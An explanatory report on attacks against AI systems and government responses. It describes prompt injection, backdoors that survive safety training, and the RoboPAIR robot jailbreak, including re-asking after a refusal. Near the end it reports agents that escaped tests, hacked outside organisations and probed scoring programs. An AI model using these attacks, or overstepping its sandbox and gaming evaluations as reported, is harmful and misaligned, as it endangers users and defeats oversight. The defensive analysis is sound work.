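# Cybersecurity of AI systems: mock attacks, immunisation and the prediction of new attacks

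## How attacks on AI systems work

Cybersecurity of AI systems means protecting systems built on machine learning from people who try to mislead them, steal from them or take them over. In machine learning, a computer derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the field's beginnings to 1988 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). By 2004 researchers had shown how junk mail could get past spam filters built with machine learning, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make neural networks mislabel their inputs.

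The security of AI systems has become more pressing with autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. These include driverless cars, robots and AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, browse, send messages or run code. An error in a model that sorts photographs produces a wrong label, but the same sort of error in an agent can send an email or delete a folder. Hijacking means an outsider taking control of what an autonomous system does, by any route. Government advisory bodies have proposed several defences against it, including mock attacks and predicting new attacks. How well any of these defences can work depends on how the attacks work.

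### Two routes into a system

An AI system is software and has many of the same weaknesses as other software. An attacker who steals the password to the account that controls an agent can give the agent orders, and one who finds an unpatched server can replace the program. The remedies, changing the password and installing the patch, are familiar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, acknowledged the overlap with other software in a January 2026 request for information on agent security, giving faulty authentication and memory management as examples.

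The other route is to exploit what the model has learned. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. When a vision model takes a doctored stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the code has run exactly as written, so there is no faulty line to correct. Engineers can retrain the model, filter its inputs or limit what the rest of the system does with its outputs, but none of these removes the vulnerability the way a patch can in a web server. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, which often comes with a formal proof of security under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no such proof, and engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice.

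One kind of attack can also make another possible. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post of January 2025, describes a test in which staff gave an agent command-line access to a simulated user's computer and planted instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The agent frequently complied. An attacker who achieves this has used a weakness of the model to gain a foothold on the machine, and can then continue by conventional means. Conversely, an intruder who copies the weights from a company's server can study the model at leisure and design attacks on it.

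### What the attacker wants, can touch and knows

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For a driverless car, one threat model might describe a vandal who wants the car to misread a road sign, can put stickers on the sign, and knows nothing about the car's software. Another might describe a supplier's employee who can alter the training images. A defence that stops the vandal's stickers from working may not protect the car against altered training images.

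Vassilev and colleagues use the same elements in their taxonomy. They separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They sort attacks by the stage at which they occur (training or use) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attack on availability stops legitimate users from getting service, an attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its data. For generative AI they add misuse, where the attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions on the system's output. Capabilities include controlling some of the training data, controlling the model's weights, sending queries and, for systems that consult outside documents, controlling a web page or file that the model will later process.

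Attackers vary in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its design, its training data and usually its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, like any customer. Grey-box attacks fall between these. White-box access is a strong assumption, but testers make it deliberately because a defence that survives a fully informed attacker should also survive one who knows less.

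Keeping a model's details secret offers limited protection against attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can mislead a classifier after relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the real target. Such attacks often work on the target too, apparently because models that have learned the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. This is a problem for makers of closed language models, because anyone can download an openly published model and use it to develop attacks.

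The taxonomy is still changing, and the 2025 edition remains the finished one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft successor with a public comment period ending on 18 December 2026. It still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on agentic systems, with a separate index of attacks on them. NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition had "AI".

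### Adversarial examples, and why small changes suffice

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives the wrong output. In one well-known demonstration, researchers caused a sign classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, though a person would still have recognised the signs.

Why should a few stickers, or a change too faint to see, have such an effect? A simple model makes the reason visible. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the results and calls the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero:

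score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change every input by at most a small amount e. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts e wherever the weight is positive and adds e wherever it is negative. Every change now pushes the same way, and the score falls by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and e = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the system no longer detects the stop sign. Yet each input contributes only about a thousandth of a point to the shift, if the weights are similar in size. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is two or three of the 256 grey levels on an ordinary screen.

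Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because most of the changes cancel out when their directions are random. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1, the typical shift is e times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.03, which is roughly a thirtieth of the shift an attacker achieves. A model can therefore perform well on grainy, badly lit photographs and still fail when an attacker makes a calculated change that is no larger.

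More inputs make the attack stronger. Suppose the picture has 100,000 inputs and training shrinks the average weight to 0.01, so that random noise has the same effect as before. The attacker's shift is now 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.01 = 10.

Over a small enough range, a neural network behaves approximately like a weighted sum. The gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each input changes slightly, takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, an early and efficient attack by Goodfellow and co-workers, uses the gradient in this way in a single step. Later methods take many small steps. The linear explanation is probably incomplete, and Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that models rely on features of an image that predict the label but don't correspond to anything humans perceive.

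Attackers face more constraints outside the laboratory. A sticker must work from different distances and angles and in changing light, and an altered computer virus must still run. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

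### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data or the weights so that the finished model misbehaves. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from its conversations with users, who corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Microsoft took it down at once.

Damage as general as Tay's is easy to notice. A backdoor is harder to find because it affects a system's behaviour only when a trigger is present. In the first published attack of this kind, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a category of their choice. The classifier learned to assign that category to any picture with the patch, but it still classified other pictures normally. An ordinary accuracy test will therefore miss such a backdoor unless the test images happen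 to contain the trigger.

An attacker can do this without breaking into the developer's computers. Developers of large models collect text and images from all over the web, and some training sets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. An attacker can also publish a model that already contains the backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Researchers have found that backdoors can survive both further training by a customer and additional safety training, so the origin of a model matters for security.

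### Theft of models and of training data

Some attacks steal from an AI system without disrupting it. In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker sends a large number of queries and uses the answers to reconstruct all or part of the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker generally cannot extract an exact copy, but a substitute that performs about as well may be enough. Using only queries, Carlini and co-workers worked out the internal width of several production language models and recovered, up to certain symmetries, the parameters of the layer that turns a model's internal state into scores for the next word. This layer is a small part of the model, but each recovered piece moves the attacker from black-box towards white-box access.

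Training data can leak because models memorise some of it. Researchers gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, many different openings and tested which of its continuations came from the training set. The simplest form of this test, called membership inference, uses the fact that training reduces a model's error on the examples it has seen, so a text with an unusually low error was probably in the training set. Continuations can include email addresses and phone numbers. Attackers can extract more when they already know more, and researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence. Larger models are more likely to reproduce training text exactly. Merely learning that someone's data was in the training set can be damaging, for instance when the set consists of patients with a rare disease and membership therefore reveals the person's diagnosis.

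### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack most relevant to AI agents. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an assistant built into an email program might open a message containing instructions to forward certain other messages to a stranger. Researchers have also shown how such a message could include instructions to send copies of it to everyone in the address book, so that it spreads like a computer worm.

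NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the system. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a direct attack the user is the attacker. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get round the model's restrictions.

A language model can follow instructions contained in outside material because it receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the web page that the agent has just opened are all part of that sequence. Developers insert markers to show where outside material begins, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned from examples to give them a certain weight. They don't prevent it from treating a sentence in the outside material as an instruction, and neither does anything else in the model's design.

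Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form that asks for, say, a name. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but current language models have no such separate channels. Agents are more exposed because the result of each action becomes part of their next input, so every page or file they open gives an attacker another chance.

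Better filters and further training can make injection and jailbreaking harder. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof about whether such attacks could ever be ruled out. Apostol Vassilev, first author of the 2025 taxonomy, extended the reasoning of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what any finite set of axioms can prove, to the guardrails on AI models. He concluded that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof concerns whether a successful prompt exists and gives no method for finding it, and NIST points out that defenders can still harden a system until it is no longer easy to exploit. Testers therefore have to measure how much effort an attack takes.

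### Measuring how often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its goal. The same test can give very different figures for the two. Suppose that each attempt on an agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, and that attackers make 100 attempts on each of 1,000 agents. The success rate is about 1 per cent per attempt but about 63 per cent per target, because the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰.

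CAISI measured the effect on real software with AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office or a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across planted text telling it to do a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The average success rate over five malicious tasks was 57 per cent on a single attempt and 80 per cent when staff tried each attack 25 times. The model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long since superseded, so the figures illustrate how the success rate depends on the number of attempts but are weak evidence about current agents.

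They also show where the simple formula fails. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would have succeeded in practically every case. The measured figure was 80 per cent, which implies that attacks failed repeatedly in some cases and succeeded easily in others. An average hides this variation, as well as differences in harm. The five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI found a low success rate for file theft, but one successful theft would matter more than many innocuous emails.

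Large public tests raise the same difficulty. CAISI helped to analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The success rate per model was therefore 100 per cent, and it would have been the same if each model had failed only once in thousands of attempts. A buyer comparing two agents also needs to know the success rate per attempt and how many attempts an attacker could make before anyone noticed.

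## What national bodies proposed and what became a requirement

Between 2019 and 2021, advisory and research bodies in India, Australia and the United States published plans for protecting AI systems from attack. An Indian task force wanted researchers to devise new attacks, Australian scientists announced a "vaccine", and an American commission called for permanent teams of mock attackers inside government. None of these bodies could require anyone to act. Legally binding rules came later, mainly from the European Union.

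### India's two expert groups

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up four committees on AI and published their reports, according to SCC Online's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has released 4 Artificial Intelligence Committees*. Committee D covered cybersecurity, safety, legal and ethical issues. Its report probably dates from 2019, since the cover of Committee C's *Report of Committee* (2019), on skills and research, is dated July 2019.

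Committee D recommended research to identify new types of vulnerability in applications built on AI, but did not specify any particular kind of test. Chronicle India's *Committee on Cyber Security, Safety, Legal and Ethical Issues* lists this recommendation alongside calls for more tools that use AI to defend computers and for competitions to find teams that deserved further support.

The committee had 11 members under Rajat Moona, director of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Bhilai. Mohan's article in the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, *Securing AI is as relevant as its use for cyber security*, quotes their view that "cyber security of AI is as relevant as AI for cyber security". They wrote that models and data need protection from manipulation. Most of the quoted passages, however, concern AI as a tool for attacking or defending ordinary computers. The members expected AI to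 discover new types of vulnerability in these computers for attackers to exploit and defenders to patch. They also expected security products to predict attackers' methods from historical data.

A much more detailed plan followed in July 2020. According to the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence at IIT Madras, K. VijayRaghavan, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, initiated a task force on "CybSec4AI". The centre's head, B. Ravindran, chaired it. The members' proposals appear in the *CybSec4AI Task Force Report* (2020) from the Society for Electronic Transactions and Security (SETS), which works under the Adviser's office.

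Despite its name, the CybSec4AI task force gave at least as much attention to using AI as a security tool as to the security of AI itself. Five of its twelve research areas are mainly about protecting machine learning: adversarial machine learning, differential privacy (a way of limiting what a system reveals about any one person), cryptography for machine learning, the resilience of classifiers, and open questions about attacks. The others include malware detection and the automation of security operations centres.

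On adversarial machine learning, the task force proposed that Indian researchers develop attacks on models during training, by poisoning, and during use, by evasion. They would also write threat models, develop systematic ways to evaluate the security of learning algorithms, and design defences. One proposed project was to make adversarial examples that fool a malware detector. This amounts to a programme of mock attacks on AI, but the proposal does not specify how new the attacks should be, since "attack strategies" could mean variants of known attacks or classes of attack that nobody has described.

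Elsewhere the members asked how a defender can tell that someone has fooled a model, how to build defences that keep working when conditions change, and whether cryptography could stop an adversary from manipulating a model's data. They also considered reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. An attacker who falsifies some rewards can teach the agent to act badly, so SETS listed this among the attacks developers need to detect and prevent.

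The task force also gave more practical advice, recommending that AI systems use more than one algorithm, with different objectives and input features. It cited evidence that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resist attack better than other classifiers. Using several algorithms can help, but an attack on one model often works on another, so engineers would have to test the combination.

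Section 7.2.3 of the report, on attack prediction, covers cyberattacks in general rather than new attacks on AI models. The task force wanted methods to infer an intruder's next step, which it called attack projection, and to estimate the intruder's goal. It suggested research on attack prediction in collaborative intrusion detection. It also wanted researchers to classify attacks in which criminals use AI, by stage of the attack, so that defenders could predict future threats. Software that forecasts an intruder's move from a stolen password to a customer database doesn't predict how someone might fool a vision model or hijack an AI agent. Committee D's proposed research on new types of vulnerability comes closer to predicting new attacks on AI models, as does the task force's own plan to develop attacks on them.

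The task force asked for Rs 635 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this was Rs 6.35 billion, or roughly 85 million US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. The main items were:

| Item | Rs crore |
|---|---:|
| Five "mission mode" projects to build finished tools with industry | 250 |
| Twenty product development projects | 100 |
| Training 2,500 trainers | 100 |
| A hundred academic research projects | 50 |
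| A central "High Quality Node" | 50 |
| Ten projects with foreign institutions | 30 |
| Resource centres, fellowships, short courses, travel and conferences | 55 |
| **Total** | **635** |

The budget's individual items add up to Rs 635 crore, but the yearly totals SETS printed add up to Rs 633 crore because of small addition errors. The budget has no separate line for attacking or protecting AI models, so Rs 635 crore is not the cost of a mock-attack programme.

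The High Quality Node would have been a partnership of institutions, possibly IIT Madras, IIT Kanpur, SETS and the computing research agency C-DAC. The task force wanted it to host a national test bed where researchers could run attack, response and defence experiments. The task force also recommended that an expert group work with standards bodies so that AI standards would take security into account. These were all requests, and neither they nor the published budget committed the government to spending the money.

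### Australia's "vaccine"

CSIRO is Australia's national science agency, and Data61 was its digital research arm. On 20 June 2019, CSIRO (2019) announced that Data61 researchers had developed techniques to protect machine learning "using a process similar to vaccination". Richard Nock, who led Data61's machine learning group, said the researchers slightly distort a collection of images and train the algorithm on these harder images. He described the resulting model as more robust and "immune to adversarial attacks".

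The comparison with vaccination describes the procedure well, since a model is exposed to a small dose of an attack and learns to resist it. But it also implies that the model becomes immune, which is a much stronger claim. Nock spoke of a "weak version of an adversary", while according to the same announcement, the training material is built from the worst possible adversarial examples and the method can withstand very strong attacks. The two descriptions are compatible if "worst" means the most damaging distortion within a size limit. But the announcement doesn't give a limit, an attack success rate or a threat model, so a reader cannot tell which attacks the model is supposed to resist.

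The announcement described research and contained no requests or requirements for companies or regulators. The underlying paper, *Monge blunts Bayes*, gives mathematical results on adversarial training and was presented a week earlier at the International Conference on Machine Learning. CSIRO also mentioned an investment of 19 million Australian dollars in AI and machine learning, but this was for work on food, health, the environment and security in general, so it should not be counted as funding for the vaccine. Data61 had separately led work on an AI ethics framework, which the Australian government released for consultation in April 2019.

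### An American call for red teams

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), created by the US Congress, issued its final report in 2021. The opening chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, names five threats to the United States. One is "adversarial AI", which covers evasion, poisoning, model copying and the use of traditional software flaws to attack AI systems.

The commissioners argued that such attacks were already affecting commercial systems and that engineers, with rare exceptions, had treated protection as an afterthought. They cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning. The survey was small and measured how prepared the organisations were, not how often attackers tried to break into their models or succeeded.

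NSCAI made two recommendations about this threat. The first was a National AI Assurance Framework, under which every agency would work out how someone might attack its key AI systems and how to defend them. The second was to create dedicated red teams, authorised attackers who would try to break AI systems and make them violate the rules for appropriate behaviour. Because few people had the necessary skills, the commissioners suggested that the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider setting up teams that could serve many AI developers across government. However, a shared team may know each system less well than the people who built it.

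The commission also wanted privacy experts on red teams and a secure development process for the government's AI, including systems it buys from companies. It was an advisory body, so these proposals needed action by Congress, the president or the agencies to take effect.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such ideas into law. Article 15 of its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, policing and running critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

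Article 15 puts much of the technical taxonomy of attacks into law. It requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the system's protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

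The article leaves the choice of method to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. It doesn't mention mock attacks, immunisation or prompt injection, although the general duty to resist outside interference seems broad enough to cover prompt injection. The words "where appropriate" leave room for providers and regulators to disagree.

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

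The Act leaves road vehicles, including driverless cars, largely to the EU's vehicle approval system. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts relevant rules under that system. Carmakers already have to comply with UN Regulation No. 155, which requires them to manage cybersecurity risks and test their protections before a vehicle type is approved. That regulation covers the whole vehicle and, unlike Article 15 of the Act, does not list attacks on machine learning.

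Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

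These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Of the rules discussed here, Article 55 contains the clearest legal duty to carry out mock attacks, but the duty applies to only a small number of models and is limited to testing that identifies systemic risks. A provider could test thoroughly whether a model will help someone build a weapon and learn little about whether a malicious web page can hijack a shopping agent that another company has built on that model.

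### The British code and the ETSI standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Developers who adopt the code must test their models and systems for security before release, and the code recommends that they use independent testers with relevant technical skills. The code distinguishes requirements from recommendations, but even the requirements apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow it.

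The government intended the code to lead to an international standard and took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation with members around the world. In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223. Around the start of 2026 it published a full European Standard, EN 304 223.

An ETSI standard is not a law, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital buying a diagnostic system, for example, could require its supplier to meet EN 304 223 and share the security test results. Regulators can also refer to a standard when deciding what counts as reasonable care. The code can therefore have practical effects without an Act of Parliament, although these depend on how many buyers ask for it.

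### American federal practice

In the United States, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their mock attacks to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its outputs are a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not bind private companies, and it excludes national security systems, which were NSCAI's main concern. It describes the required testing only in general terms, so an agency could comply by measuring a system's accuracy in realistic conditions, without hiring anyone to attack it.

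Among federal bodies, CAISI, whose hijacking tests appear in the previous section, most closely resembles the commission's red teams in its work. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Its January 2026 request for information on agent security gathered evidence but imposed no requirements, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks is guidance, not a requirement.

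In 2021, NSCAI suggested that red teams under the defence and intelligence authorities attack the government's own AI. CAISI's work only partly matches that plan, because CAISI belongs to a civilian agency and its published tests have mostly been of commercial models. The tests are good evidence that federal staff now carry out mock attacks on AI, but they provide little evidence about whether each agency attacks the systems it uses.

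### India after the task force

India has continued to rely on guidelines. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released on 5 November 2025, carry no penalties of their own. They contain seven principles, including "Safety, Resilience & Sustainability" and "Innovation over Restraint", as well as recommendations under six headings, an action plan and practical advice for developers and regulators. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, calls the guidelines a foundational reference for policymakers, researchers and industry.

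The committee, made up of members of both houses of India's parliament, presented its findings on 30 March 2026. It urged the government to explore a comprehensive law against misuse of AI, such as financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, but did not recommend mock attacks on AI systems. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* similarly lists deepfakes, cyber threats, AI-based surveillance and financial fraud among the risks. A law against misuse would deal with people who use AI against others, but would not necessarily require the owner of an AI system to protect it from attack.

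MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that India's Information Technology Act of 2000 applies to AI as it does to any other computer resource. The Act makes unauthorised access and data tampering offences, so someone who breaks into an AI system can face prosecution. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires organisations that handle personal data, including those that run AI systems, to take reasonable security measures. Fines for failing to prevent data breaches can reach Rs 250 crore. As the ministries described them to the committee, neither law sets out a test for adversarial examples or poisoning. A Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act was still in preparation in March 2026.

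Budgets also suggest the government's priorities. In March 2024 the cabinet approved Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" programme receives Rs 20.46 crore, or about 0.2 per cent, while computing capacity receives Rs 4,563.36 crore. The CybSec4AI task force requested Rs 635 crore, about 31 times the safety allocation. The comparison is rough, because much of the requested money would have gone to training and to tools that use AI for defence.

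The programme has nevertheless paid for some related work. Its first call for projects drew more than 2,000 responses, from which the government selected eight, including tools for auditing algorithms and for testing AI governance. A second call included "stress testing tools", which could be useful for mock attacks, depending on what the developers build. The government has also launched an IndiaAI Safety Institute, which will work through a network of universities, research bodies and companies. At the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in 2026, a working group proposed a shared collection of safety tools, benchmarks and standards, with voluntary participation.

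The committee's evidence covered two sectors where an attack on an autonomous system could have physical effects. For electricity, the Ministry of Power said that new cybersecurity regulations were nearly complete and would keep control of equipment such as solar inverters within India. This would protect against a foreign operator or supplier, but it addresses conventional network security more than weaknesses in a learned model.

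The Ministry of Defence told the Standing Committee that AI techniques are poorly suited to verified decision-making and are likely to produce unintended outcomes. It also pointed out that countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomy in weapons, which makes limits hard to set. The committee asked the ministry to report back on how it would deal with these difficulties, but did not recommend a particular method of testing.

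Storyboard18's separate coverage of an Indian parliamentary panel on cybercrime reported a warning that criminals could cause physical harm by hijacking connected devices, from smart homes to autonomous vehicles. The panel's remedies included real-time intelligence systems, ethical AI regulation, audits of cloud services and stronger cross-border enforcement. A cloud audit might uncover a badly protected server that gives access to a fleet of vehicles, but it would be less likely to reveal a weakness in the vehicles' vision model unless the auditors tested that too.

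### Proposals and rules at a glance

The table lists the proposals and rules in order of date, with their legal force as of October 2026.

| Body | Date | Proposal or rule | Legal force | Evidence of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY Committee D, India | About 2019 | Research to identify new types of vulnerability in AI applications | Advisory | The 2020 task force proposed related research; no direct link established |
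| CSIRO, Australia | June 2019 | "Vaccinate" models by training them on distorted examples | None; a research announcement | Researchers presented a paper at a major conference |
| CybSec4AI task force, India (SETS) | July 2020 | Develop attacks on AI, evaluate its security, design defences; separately, predict cyberattacks in general | Advisory; a request for Rs 635 crore | Funding not confirmed |
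| NSCAI, United States | 2021 | Threat framework for all agencies; dedicated AI red teams | Advisory | Partial: CAISI carries out mock attacks, mostly on commercial models |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted 2024 | High-risk systems must resist poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Not yet due |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 55 | Adopted 2024 | Adversarial testing and cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Duties in application; older models have until August 2027 |
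| UK government | January 2025 | Code of practice with 13 principles, including security testing before release | Voluntary | ETSI built a standard on it |
| White House budget office, United States | April 2025 | Agencies must test high-impact AI before use | Binding on federal agencies, except for national security systems | Compliance by individual agencies not established |
| ETSI | April 2025; European Standard around the turn of 2026 | Baseline security requirements for AI | Voluntary unless a contract or rule adopts it | Specification and standard published |
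| CAISI, United States | Since June 2025 | Tests of AI models and methods for measuring hijacking | Voluntary agreements and guidance | Published tests and a large public competition |
| Government of India | November 2025 | AI Governance Guidelines | Guidance | Safety institute launched; call for stress-testing tools |
| Standing Committee, India | March 2026 | Explore a law against the misuse of AI; no call for mock attacks on AI | Advisory | Digital India Act still in preparation that month |

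## The argument that hacked autonomous systems will be put to malicious use

The proposals in India, Australia and the United States assume that people will hijack autonomous systems and use them to do harm. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. An outsider can take the system over.
2. The takeover gives the outsider the system's own powers.
3. Those powers are enough to cause serious harm.
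4. Nothing stops the harm in time.

All four premises must hold in the same case. An attacker who hijacks a chatbot with no tools gains almost nothing, while a bank's payment agent has dangerous powers but may be hard to reach. A defender can therefore prevent serious harm by making any one premise false. Even if all four hold, an attacker only could do serious harm. Whether anyone will do so also depends on motive, and actual crimes are better evidence of motive than laboratory tests are.

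### Hijacking, misuse and accidents

Hijacking requires an outsider, whereas a man who orders his own robot to ram a neighbour's fence is misusing a system he already controls. Better passwords and patches would not stop him, because he is an authorised user, but the law or a robot that refused the order might. Research on hijacking and research on misuse by owners overlap, because a robot that obeys a harmful order from its owner will probably obey the same order from an intruder who has gained the owner's access.

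An agent can also do harm when no attacker is involved. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents running on the company's models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they were looking for solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in August that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reported apparent hacking attempts on the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada by agents seeking public data. Researchers linked some of the attempts to OpenAI. There is no sign that an outsider had hijacked any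 of these agents, so the words "if hacked" cover only part of the danger. Limiting what an agent can reach works whatever the cause of the harmful action, including in cases like these, where keeping intruders out would not have helped.

### Vehicles and robots

The best-known remote takeover of a machine involved a car with a human driver. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway. Greenberg described the test in *Hackers Remotely Kill a Jeep on the Highway* (2015). The researchers got in through the entertainment system and disabled the accelerator, so the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, away from the motorway, they disabled the brakes and the car slid into a ditch. They could steer the car only in reverse.

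The Jeep hack was a demonstration, and nobody was hurt. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. The Jeep was not autonomous, and the flaw was in conventional software, so the case is not evidence about weaknesses in learned models. It does show that an outsider many miles away can reach a car's physical controls through a part unrelated to driving. A driverless car has the same kind of connections and no driver to respond to an attack.

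Robots controlled by language models can also fail because of what the model has learned. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, attacked three systems with a program called RoboPAIR. In each round, one language model writes a prompt and the robot's model answers. Two more models score the answer, one for how harmful it is and the other for whether the robot could carry it out. The first model uses the scores to improve its prompt, for up to ten rounds. The second score is needed because an earlier program, designed to attack chatbots, often produced commands the robot did not have.

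The researchers chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each task five times. They also tested simpler methods, such as asking directly and, after a refusal, asking again with fewer details about the situation.

| System | Attacker's access | Direct request | Second request with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
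| Nvidia Dolphins, a self-driving model | Full | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot using GPT-4o | Partial | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog using GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The second request worked almost as well as RoboPAIR and takes no special skill. Robey and colleagues attribute its success to a difference between harmful text and harmful movement. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous in any conversation, but an order to walk forward is dangerous only if somebody is in the way, so a model that judges only the words is unlikely to refuse it.

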